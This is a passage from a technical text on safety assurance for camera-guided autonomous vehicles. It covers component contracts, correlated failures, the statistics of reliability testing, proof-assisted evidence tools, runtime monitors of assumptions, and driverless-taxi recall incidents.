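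Neither component has breached its contract. The estimate was within 2.5 m of the distance it referred to, and the planner's assumption was false, so its contract required nothing. The mistake was to treat the two distances as one variable. With a delay of τ seconds, the correct condition is

2.5 + 0.5 · r + 15 · τ ≤ 5.5

which allows at most 0.2 s on a dry road.

A mismatch of units has a similar effect. If the detector reports distance in feet and the planner treats it as metres, the car starts braking 25 feet (7.6 m) from the obstacle and hits it at about 11.6 m/s, even if every estimate is perfect. The first test drive would reveal that error, but it might not reveal a delay that reaches 0.3 s only when the processor is busy.

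*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes the general point that contracts are not enough if the interfaces between components do not preserve the meaning the contracts depend on. In three of the 62 crashes Goyal and colleagues recorded, the car and all its components had satisfied their contracts. Another vehicle had run into the car while changing lanes and dragged it along. The contracts used the corners of a vehicle's outline to determine whether it was ahead, and no corner was ahead. The crash check used the vehicle's centre, which did move ahead. A contract should therefore give the unit, reference point and time of measurement for every quantity that passes between components.

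### When each component relies on the other

In a closed loop, components often depend on each other. Suppose the detector is accurate as long as the car drives at 15 m/s or less, because higher speeds blur the image. The planner keeps the car at 15 m/s or less as long as the estimates are accurate. These guarantees alone don't prove that the car never exceeds 15 m/s, because using each to discharge the other's assumption is circular.

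That conclusion is wrong. A car driving at 20 m/s with blurred images satisfies both contracts because both assumptions are false. Checking the first condition of Goyal and colleagues reveals the error, since both components satisfy their contracts while the system violates its own.

The argument becomes sound if the contracts refer to successive steps and the car starts correctly:

- At step 0, the speed is at most 15 m/s.
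- If the speed is at most 15 m/s at step t, the estimate is accurate at step t.
- If the estimate is accurate at step t, the speed is at most 15 m/s at step t + 1.

The speed at step 0 now ensures an accurate estimate at step 0, which ensures the speed at step 1, and so on. Each guarantee depends only on earlier ones. This reasoning works for requirements that something bad never happens, but not for requirements that something good eventually happens. For example, if the contracts of two cars at a junction each require the car to drive on eventually, provided the other does, both cars can wait forever without violating their contracts.

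Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, use step-by-step reasoning of this kind for database protocols. For each component, they find a condition that the component's own steps preserve under its contract's assumption. Together, these conditions prove the whole system safe. With some human help, their method handled an industrial protocol used at MongoDB that was beyond existing automatic methods.

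A learned detector makes the chain fragile. If one estimate is inaccurate, the planner has no obligation at the next step, the car may speed up, and the detector's guarantee then lapses too. The simplest rule for combining two components avoids this because it does not allow circular reasoning. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) reports that the rule has still proved quite useful in practice. Engineers could give the car a speed limiter that does not use the camera. The detector could then rely on the speed limit without the limit depending on the detector.

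### Failures that coincide

Contracts for learned components usually hold only with some probability, so engineers also have to combine probabilities. If two components each fail with probability 0.001 per trip, the probability that the system fails depends on whether it needs both components or only one.

| The system fails if | Failures are independent | Fog causes both failures | Limit without any assumption |
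|---|---|---|---|
| either component fails | 0.001999 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| both components fail | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Suppose two components each fail with probability 0.001. If the system needs both, adding the probabilities gives an upper bound of 0.002 on the chance of system failure, however the failures are related, and assuming independence would lower this only slightly. If one component backs up the other, assuming independence lowers the bound from 0.001 to 0.000001. Without evidence about how the failures are related, engineers can claim only 0.001, the same figure as for one component with no backup.

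As with glare during taxiing, a shared cause makes the product too low even if it does not always cause a failure. If 1% of trips are foggy, and each component fails on 10% of those trips and never otherwise, each has an overall failure probability of 0.001. But even if the components fail independently within the fog, both fail on 0.01 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.0001 of all trips, which is 100 times the product.

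*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines how the reliability of separately written programs that vote on each output depends on whether they fail independently. If three programs each fail once in a million executions and run once a second, the probability of system failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour with independent failures, but could be as high as about 1% per hour without independence. The paper cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together so often that Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

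Testing can refute the claim that very reliable components fail independently, but it can hardly establish it. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were 1,000 times higher, a 100-year test would probably show no coincident failures. Two networks trained on the same images have at least as much in common as two programs written from the same specification, so there is little reason to expect their failures to be more independent.

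### From frames to hours

A detector's test results usually refer to images, whereas a safety requirement refers to hours or trips. Suppose a network makes no error on 11,108 independent images, the number that Boeing supplied for TaxiNet. (TaxiNet itself made thousands of errors on them.) With 95% confidence, its error probability per image is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/11,108) ≈ 3 / 11,108 ≈ 0.00027

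At 20 frames a second, an hour has 72,000 frames. Adding the limit on the error probability for each frame gives 72,000 · 0.00027 ≈ 19. Since no probability exceeds 1, this sum puts no useful limit on the chance of an error during the hour. The sum passes 1 after about three minutes. A flawless test on more than 11,000 images is therefore compatible with at least one error in practically every hour of driving.

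To support a limit of 0.001 per hour this way, the engineers need an error probability of at most 0.001 / 72,000, or about 1.4 · 10⁻⁸ per frame. Demonstrating that takes about 216 million independent frames without an error. Alternatively, they can treat each hour as one test. About 3,000 clean hours are then enough, by the same calculation that gave 299 clean images for a 1% miss rate.

Both methods involve the same amount of video, because 216 million frames at 20 a second last about 3,000 hours. But successive frames resemble each other, so counting frames would require images from 216 million separate occasions, while testing whole hours requires only that the hours be independent and representative. It also lets the engineers count only harmful failures, such as the runs of bad frames in the braking example.

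### Failures too rare to test for

A developer with a fleet can run three thousand hours of tests, but 0.001 failures per hour is far too many for a safety-critical function. Butler and Finelli consider a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours on average. Observing one failure would therefore take more than a million years with one test system, or about 114 years with 10,000.

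They also examine whether finding and fixing errors can shorten the testing time. Developers can fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate it. For one program in their data, the curve reaches the target failure rate only after 23 corrections, and finding the last error would take about 340,000 years. Testing is feasible only for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected time is 16 days. A perception component that receives 20 camera images a second does not meet the first condition.

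Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They found that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries takes hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, so test driving alone cannot provide the evidence before release. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure again follows the rule of dividing three by the target rate.

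The time this takes depends on the size of the fleet. One of the study's best-known figures, 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, questions that assumption. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would take 14 years to cover the same distance and about five months to cover 275 million miles. This is a fair objection to the number of years, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to releasing the system before the evidence exists. Any significant software update during the test also changes the system whose reliability the miles are supposed to show.

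### What earlier evidence can add

These calculations ignore anything known about the system before the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) add earlier evidence through Bayesian inference, which updates a probability as data arrive. In the classical calculation, 95% confidence means that a system whose failure rate exceeds the limit would have had at most a 5% probability of passing the test, but in the Bayesian one it means that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

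Bayesian inference normally requires a full probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. The method of Zhao and colleagues needs only a partial statement, such as "with probability θ, the failure rate is at most ε". It then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. For a limit p and n hours without a failure, the resulting confidence is

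θ · (1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ · (1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ) · (1 − p)ⁿ)

Applied to a limit of 0.001 per hour and an engineering target 100 times stricter, the formula gives these test lengths for 95% confidence:

| Confidence before the test that the system meets the stricter target | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,190 |
| 50% | about 2,970 |
| 90% | about 755 |
| 95% | none |

Good earlier evidence thus cuts the test to a quarter. In the last row, an engineer who is already 95% sure needs no test at all, so the safety claim rests entirely on what justifies the 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying it with verified safety subsystems that are simple enough to avoid machine learning, together with the record of similar systems. For a network with no such subsystem around it, there is much less evidence to draw on, and a high θ would be little more than an opinion.

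Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if the assessor also doubts that the tests are independent, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero. This happens because an unreliable system can also produce very long clean runs if conditions stay favourable. More of the same driving cannot rule this out, so the engineers need evidence that conditions varied.

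They also find that coarse records can make a cautious calculation too optimistic. The log for a monitor that decides whether to intervene should record missed dangers and needless interventions separately, instead of just counting errors.

### Mixing proof, testing and assumption

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts supported by different kinds of evidence. The tool builds on Scenic, a language for describing random traffic scenes, and uses Pacti for many of the contract calculations. The engineer describes each component by its inputs, outputs, sensor readings and actions. Contracts use temporal logic and can refer to true positions in the simulator as well as to a component's outputs. For example, one contract requires full braking at every step where the estimated distance is below a safety threshold.

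Each contract needs one of three kinds of support:

- **Testing** in simulation gives a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds, with a stated confidence.
- **Proof** in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer checks, gives a probability of 1.
- **Assumption** lets the engineer enter a probability and a confidence directly, for instance from a manufacturer's data sheet.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the tool calculates that both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This bound again comes from adding the failure probabilities, so the components don't need to be independent. The tool also multiplies the confidence levels of the pieces of evidence, which does require the evidence to be independent. That requirement matters little here, because two confidence levels of 99.9% give 99.8% with or without it.

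The main example is a car that must stay more than 5 m behind the vehicle ahead. It estimates the distance by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the other vehicle is at least 1.8 m wide, the laser is equally accurate in clear weather, and the camera has no accuracy guarantee. If the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median is too, because it always lies within the range of their two readings. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. The proof covered 35% of the scenes, which left the whole test budget for the other 65%.

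| | Testing all scenes | Proof for 35%, tests for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance accurate throughout a run | at least 92.55% | at least 95.59% |
| Brakes respond as specified (assumed) | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Car keeps its distance | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% |

Both columns show results after eight hours of simulation, at 99.8% confidence. The combined method took 15 minutes to beat the result that testing everything reached in eight hours.

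In the second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind and must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the scenes. In the remaining 47%, 1,738 simulations produced no failures, which limits the failure probability there to 0.40%. The failure probability over all scenes is then at most 0.47 · 0.40%, or 0.19%, so the requirement holds with a probability of at least 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone. Vin and colleagues spent considerable time writing the car's proofs by hand, while the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. The engineers did not have to trust the tool because Lean checked the proofs.

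The improvement depends on the sensor guarantees, which the tool treats as certain. If the guarantees failed in 5% of the car scenes they cover, the final figure would be up to 1.75 percentage points too high. The simulated sensors also favour the median. The radar reads too long when it fails and the laser reads too short, so if both fail, the median is the camera's reading, which is the true distance plus a little random noise. The simulation doesn't use a neural network to process images, and it doesn't make the camera fail in the snow that makes the laser fail. Two sensors that failed in the same direction would make the median wrong. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to later work.

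A figure of 94.59% per run is also far below a usable safety level, since it allows a failure in more than one run in 20. The example is more convincing as a way of organising evidence. If developers retrain the camera network, they have to repeat the perception tests, but the proofs about the braking logic and the median and the evidence for the brakes remain valid.

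## Handling assumptions about the environment that cannot be checked in advance

The proof about the car with three distance sensors relied on the car's radar and laser being accurate. Every contract for a camera-guided vehicle contains similar assumptions. Engineers can prepare for a false assumption only if they know when they would discover it and from what evidence.

### When an assumption can turn out to be false

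The table sorts assumptions about the braking car by the earliest point at which evidence is likely to contradict them.

| Earliest evidence | Assumption | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Design time | A pedestrian 40 m away is at least 40 pixels tall in the image | A calculation from the lens and the image sensor |
| Testing | The brakes deliver 6 m/s² on wet asphalt | A brake test on a wet track |
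| Operation | In any ten successive frames, at most two contain no usable image | A counter in the car |
| After a failure | The camera and the radar never both miss a type of obstacle that the tests left out | A collision, since neither sensor reports anything |
| Never, in practice | Obstacles that look exactly like the road occur less than once in 10 billion km | More driving than the fleet will ever do |

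If a specification assumes that a certain kind of obstacle appears once per 10 billion km, a fleet that drives 100 million km a year would meet one per century on average. If such obstacles were ten times as common as assumed, the fleet would still meet only one per decade on average, and a single early encounter would not disprove the assumption.

Additional equipment can make an assumption easier to check. If the car also carries a laser scanner, an object that only the scanner detects can reveal during operation that the camera and radar have both missed something. Reviewing recordings of near misses has a similar effect.

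Each assumption in the table should be one that an observation could contradict, which rules out "The environment behaves reasonably." An engineer can replace it by identifying the behaviour that would break the proof and specifying that behaviour numerically. At 15 m/s, the car needs 18.75 m to stop and may travel another 0.75 m before the next estimate. The proof therefore requires the assumption that nobody enters the car's lane less than 19.5 m ahead when it is travelling at 15 m/s. A single recording of a pedestrian stepping out 12 m ahead of the car at that speed would contradict this assumption.

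In a city, the assumption that no one steps out too close for the car to stop will sometimes be false, so the engineer can weaken it to "at most once per 100,000 km". Recordings of 300,000 km without such an event would support the weaker assumption with 95% confidence. The contract should also state what the car does when the assumption fails. If someone steps out 10 m ahead, full braking still cuts the impact speed from 15 to about 10.7 m/s, so the engineer can require that reduction even though the car can't avoid the collision.

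### What published guarantees take for granted

The survey by Li and colleagues shows that researchers rarely write assumptions about cameras and networks this precisely. It covers 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, of which 36 concern control, 43 verification, and 25 runtime assurance (checks and interventions during operation). In each paper, the team marked every guarantee, the stated or implied assumptions behind it, and any remark on what happens if an assumption fails. They then labelled each assumption by subject, tried to write it as a formula, and grouped the labels into four categories. In total, they identified 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

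An assumption could have several labels. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting performance guarantees. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare and usually described a property imposed in training, such as a limit on how sharply the output may change with the input. Most papers treated the network like any other smooth function.

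A paper about a system without a camera has no perception assumption to state, so a low share does not by itself show a gap. Li and colleagues also warn that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing under their broad "abstraction" label, that their sample probably includes too little perception work, and that page limits may explain some omissions. The survey therefore describes what researchers write down, which may differ from what builders of real vehicles know.

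Their advice to researchers covers four points:

- **Starting states.** State whether the guarantee depends on where the system starts. If so, give the shape and size of the starting set and show how the result changes with its size.
- **Sensing and perception.** State limits on noise, missing readings and delay, and the lowest acceptable detection rate for safety-critical objects. Show what happens when these limits loosen.
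- **The network.** Report a few measured properties, such as the largest change in output per unit change in input, the calibration error, or the limits of the operating domain.
- **Uncertainty.** Name each source of randomness and the accepted risk.

For the last point they propose a template with two probabilities:

Pr over data collection [ Pr over runs [the guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

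The conformal bound that used the 939th smallest of 1,000 errors has this form, with α = 0.1 (90% coverage) and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence).

The survey cites a safety proof as an example of an explicit sensing assumption. The proof allows at most k missing measurements in every window of m. The usable-image assumption in the table above uses the same form. A program can check it by counting, so it is a good candidate for a runtime monitor.

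### From an assumption to a monitor

A runtime monitor never observes the true state, so it has to rely on camera images, estimates, commands, wheel speeds and sometimes the network's internal values. The guard for TaxiNet used such internal values to reject doubtful images. For the braking car, a simple monitor could compare successive distance estimates. At 15 m/s, the distance to a stationary obstacle should fall by 0.75 m from one estimate to the next. If it falls by 3 m, either an estimate is wrong or the obstacle is moving.

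Many monitors look for unusual inputs without any link to a proof. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, point out that nobody can tell how far an unusual picture of a stop sign undermines a proof that the car avoids collisions. They start from the proof instead:

1. Divide the possible starting states and model parameters into cells. Discard the cells in which a simulation fails, and try to prove the rest safe. The proved cells together form the assumption.
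2. Split this assumption into parts that a monitor can track, joined by "and" or "or", so that the parts together imply the whole.
3. Build a monitor for each part that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. Calibrate it on recorded runs, so that the part holds in about 80% of the moments with a confidence of 0.8.
4. Combine the confidences according to the "and" and "or" of step 2.

If M₁ and M₂ are the two confidences, and if the two parts hold or fail independently, the combined confidence is

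both parts needed: M₁ · M₂

either part enough: M₁ + M₂ − M₁ · M₂

For confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the first formula gives 0.72 and the second 0.98. Without independence, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8 in the first case and from 0.9 to 1 in the second.

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove how far the product can mislead. Suppose the monitors' confidences are wrong by at most e₁ and e₂. When the product is x, and larger than both errors, the probability that both parts hold is at least

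(x − e₁) · (x − e₂)

With a product of 0.9 and errors of 0.05, that is only 0.72. The proof relies on several independence conditions, which the paper assumes for simplicity.

The tests used two simulated systems with neural controllers. In the first, an underpowered car had to reach the top of a valley within 110 steps by swinging back and forth to gain speed. One monitor estimated whether the starting conditions and sensor noise lay in the region covered by the proof. The other checked whether the last six observations fitted the model, which assumed the gentler of two possible slopes. In the second system, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, and in a third of the runs one of its fins could jam. The data came from 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle.

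The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The separation score is the probability that a safe case receives a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Overconfidence is the most that the stated confidence exceeded the real frequency of safety in any of ten confidence ranges.

| Monitor | Separation, car | Separation, underwater vehicle | Overconfidence, car | Overconfidence, underwater vehicle |
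|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alone | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Second alone | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Bayesian rule learned from joint data | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The product does better than either monitor alone, though only slightly better than the underwater vehicle's better monitor. An overconfidence of 0.18 is still large for a safety function. Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. This removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car, whose second monitor became less reliable when it was at least 90% confident. They suggest using such confidences as an early warning, not as the final basis for deciding whether a system is safe. Neither system used a camera, so the results don't show how well anyone can monitor assumptions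 about images.

An alarm is useful only if a false assumption usually leads to harm. It usually did for the car and the underwater vehicle, where only 18% and 6% of cases with a false assumption, respectively, ended safely. It did so much less often for the simulated highway car, whose perception module often broke its contract without a crash. A narrow assumption makes the proof easier but causes more unnecessary alarms. If the proof assumes noise-free measurements, for example, the monitor will sound almost constantly.

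### Where monitoring stops helping

The monitor that compares successive distances cannot detect a constant error. If every estimate is 6 m too long, the estimates still fall by the expected 0.75 m, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the error exceeds the 5.5 m allowance. More processing of the same images may not help, because a camera fault can affect both the monitor and the perception module. A radar or a surveyed landmark could reveal the error, provided it does not fail in the same conditions.

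Detecting a violated assumption also takes time. At 20 estimates a second, a monitor that waits for six new estimates takes 0.3 s. The car travels 4.5 m in that time, which uses up most of the allowance. Some violations can be detected only when it is too late to act. The car cannot measure how much braking force the road supports without loading the tyres, so it may not detect ice until it has to stop. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes an extreme case, a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. The system can stop the vehicle from driving on unnoticed after a collision, but it cannot prevent the collision.

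Making the monitor more sensitive causes more false alarms. At 20 frames a second, one false alarm in every 10,000 frames interrupts the car about every eight minutes.

An alarm also needs a safe response. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one. The simpler controller has its own contract. If it brakes at a gentle 4 m/s², it needs about 28 m to stop from 15 m/s, so the monitor must switch before the learned controller would have started braking at 25 m. Stopping can itself be dangerous in a freeway lane or in front of a fire engine. Asking a remote human for help adds the assumption that the human answers correctly and in time.

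### Road incidents as tests

Recent incidents with driverless taxis show which of these assumptions fail in practice. The manufacturers' recall reports, published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describe what the vehicles did. The cause field is blank in the reports on closed freeway lanes, smoke and school buses, although the school-bus report explains the behaviour elsewhere.

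According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to handle closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

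According to the report, the cars in the Phoenix events did not recognise the signs. In the Bay Area, it says, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A contract requiring the perception module to report every closed lane would have exposed the recognition failure but not the error in priorities. The update changed both recognition and priorities, which suggests that Waymo found weaknesses in each, but the public record does not identify the cause for any one of the seven cars.

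Two of Waymo's remedies match methods described above. Its cars now slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which combines a monitor with a cautious response. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures, so it can check part of the assumption before a trip without relying on the camera.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns 105 vehicles and one event on 20 June. An empty vehicle encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which nobody had marked with cones. The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Emergency workers put out cones afterwards.

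The report establishes that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The hard braking suggests that the vehicle recognised the danger late, but the report does not state when it first detected anything. It also doesn't show whether anyone had written a requirement for smoke or assumed that cones would mark a fire scene. The update enhanced an "existing capability", so smoke was not entirely new to the designers. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, as one would expect when only a rare scene can contradict an assumption. Interference with emergency workers was less rare. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US vehicle safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of such interference by driverless vehicles.

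Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads a car may detect a flooded lane that could be impassable and slow down without stopping. In that case the perception module detects the flooding, so the fault lies in the response or in the requirement behind it. NHTSA lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy, which amounts to narrowing the operational design domain until a permanent remedy is ready.

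**School buses.** US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars stopped and then drove on too early. The software contained a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had not caused this behaviour until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then classified the stopped cars as obstructing the bus, so they moved. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

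On this account, the cars had detected the bus, and the fault arose from the interaction between a new prediction component and an old planning rule. This can happen when engineers replace a component without checking that the new one meets the contract other components rely on. Whether such a contract existed is unknown. The remedy gives staying stopped priority over not obstructing others, so the order of the two requirements had evidently been wrong or missing.

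The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from the regulator, gives a preliminary account of a later incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, a car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote employee a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car did what a good monitor should do by stopping and reporting uncertainty, but the fallback to a remote employee failed. The account does not explain why the employee answered incorrectly, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

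On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also assess the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA states that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total is confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

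The regulator's statement shows that incidents continued after the update, but not that the update had no effect. The first known incident happened on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the update was complete, and the query opened almost a year after that incident. If incidents had occurred at a constant weekly rate, about 86% would have come after the update. "Most" could mean more or less than that, and the number of cars and school days also changed. The Austin encounter shows that at least one later incident involved a remote employee's error, which the update did not address.

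### Is a guarantee worth having if nobody can check its world model?

Here, a world model is any description of the surroundings that a proof relies on, such as a set of equations, a generated camera image or a list of objects and their positions. A proof about the model applies to the vehicle only if the assumptions linking the two are true, so people disagree about the value of a guarantee when some of those assumptions cannot be checked.

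The case against such guarantees starts from a simple bound. If p is the probability of a collision on a trip where all assumptions hold, and q is the probability that at least one is false, then

probability of a collision ≤ p + q

Suppose a proof gives p as one in a billion, but an assumption fails on one trip in 1,000. The overall bound is then about one in 1,000, and a better proof would barely change it. Estimating q, the probability that an assumption fails, also requires representative trips, and those trips could be used to measure the collision rate directly, as with camera surrogates. And q cannot be estimated for a situation that nobody thought to include. Critics can cite the hidden fire scene, or the combination of a courtesy rule and a new prediction method, as examples. A proof that omitted these would have been correct but useless, and somebody might have released the system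 sooner because the bound was so precise.

Defenders of proofs can reply that testing also depends on an uncheckable assumption, that future roads will resemble the test roads. To write a proof, engineers must at least list what they rely on, and many items on that list are far easier to check than the collision rate. A brake test takes an afternoon, whereas demonstrating a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. Assumptions also tend to fail more often than cars crash, so engineers can find and correct problems before anyone is hurt. Engineers attempting a proof can also find dangers that testing would miss, such as the near-collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype.

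*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends formal reasoning over an explicit list of objects and relations, but warns against treating that list as certain, because perception errors carry over into it and hidden objects may be missing from it. A component should be able to report "unknown", and the system should have a safe response when it does.

The critics seem right about the number, because an engineer who claims one collision in a billion trips has to justify q as well as p, and q is mostly a matter of judgement for assumptions in the last two rows of the table above. But their argument counts against quoting p alone, not against doing the proof. A proof whose assumptions all belong to the first three rows gives engineers a list of things to test and monitor, which a collision count does not. If a proof relies on an assumption that only a collision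 could contradict, the contract should name the assumption and the person who accepted it, and justify the value of q.
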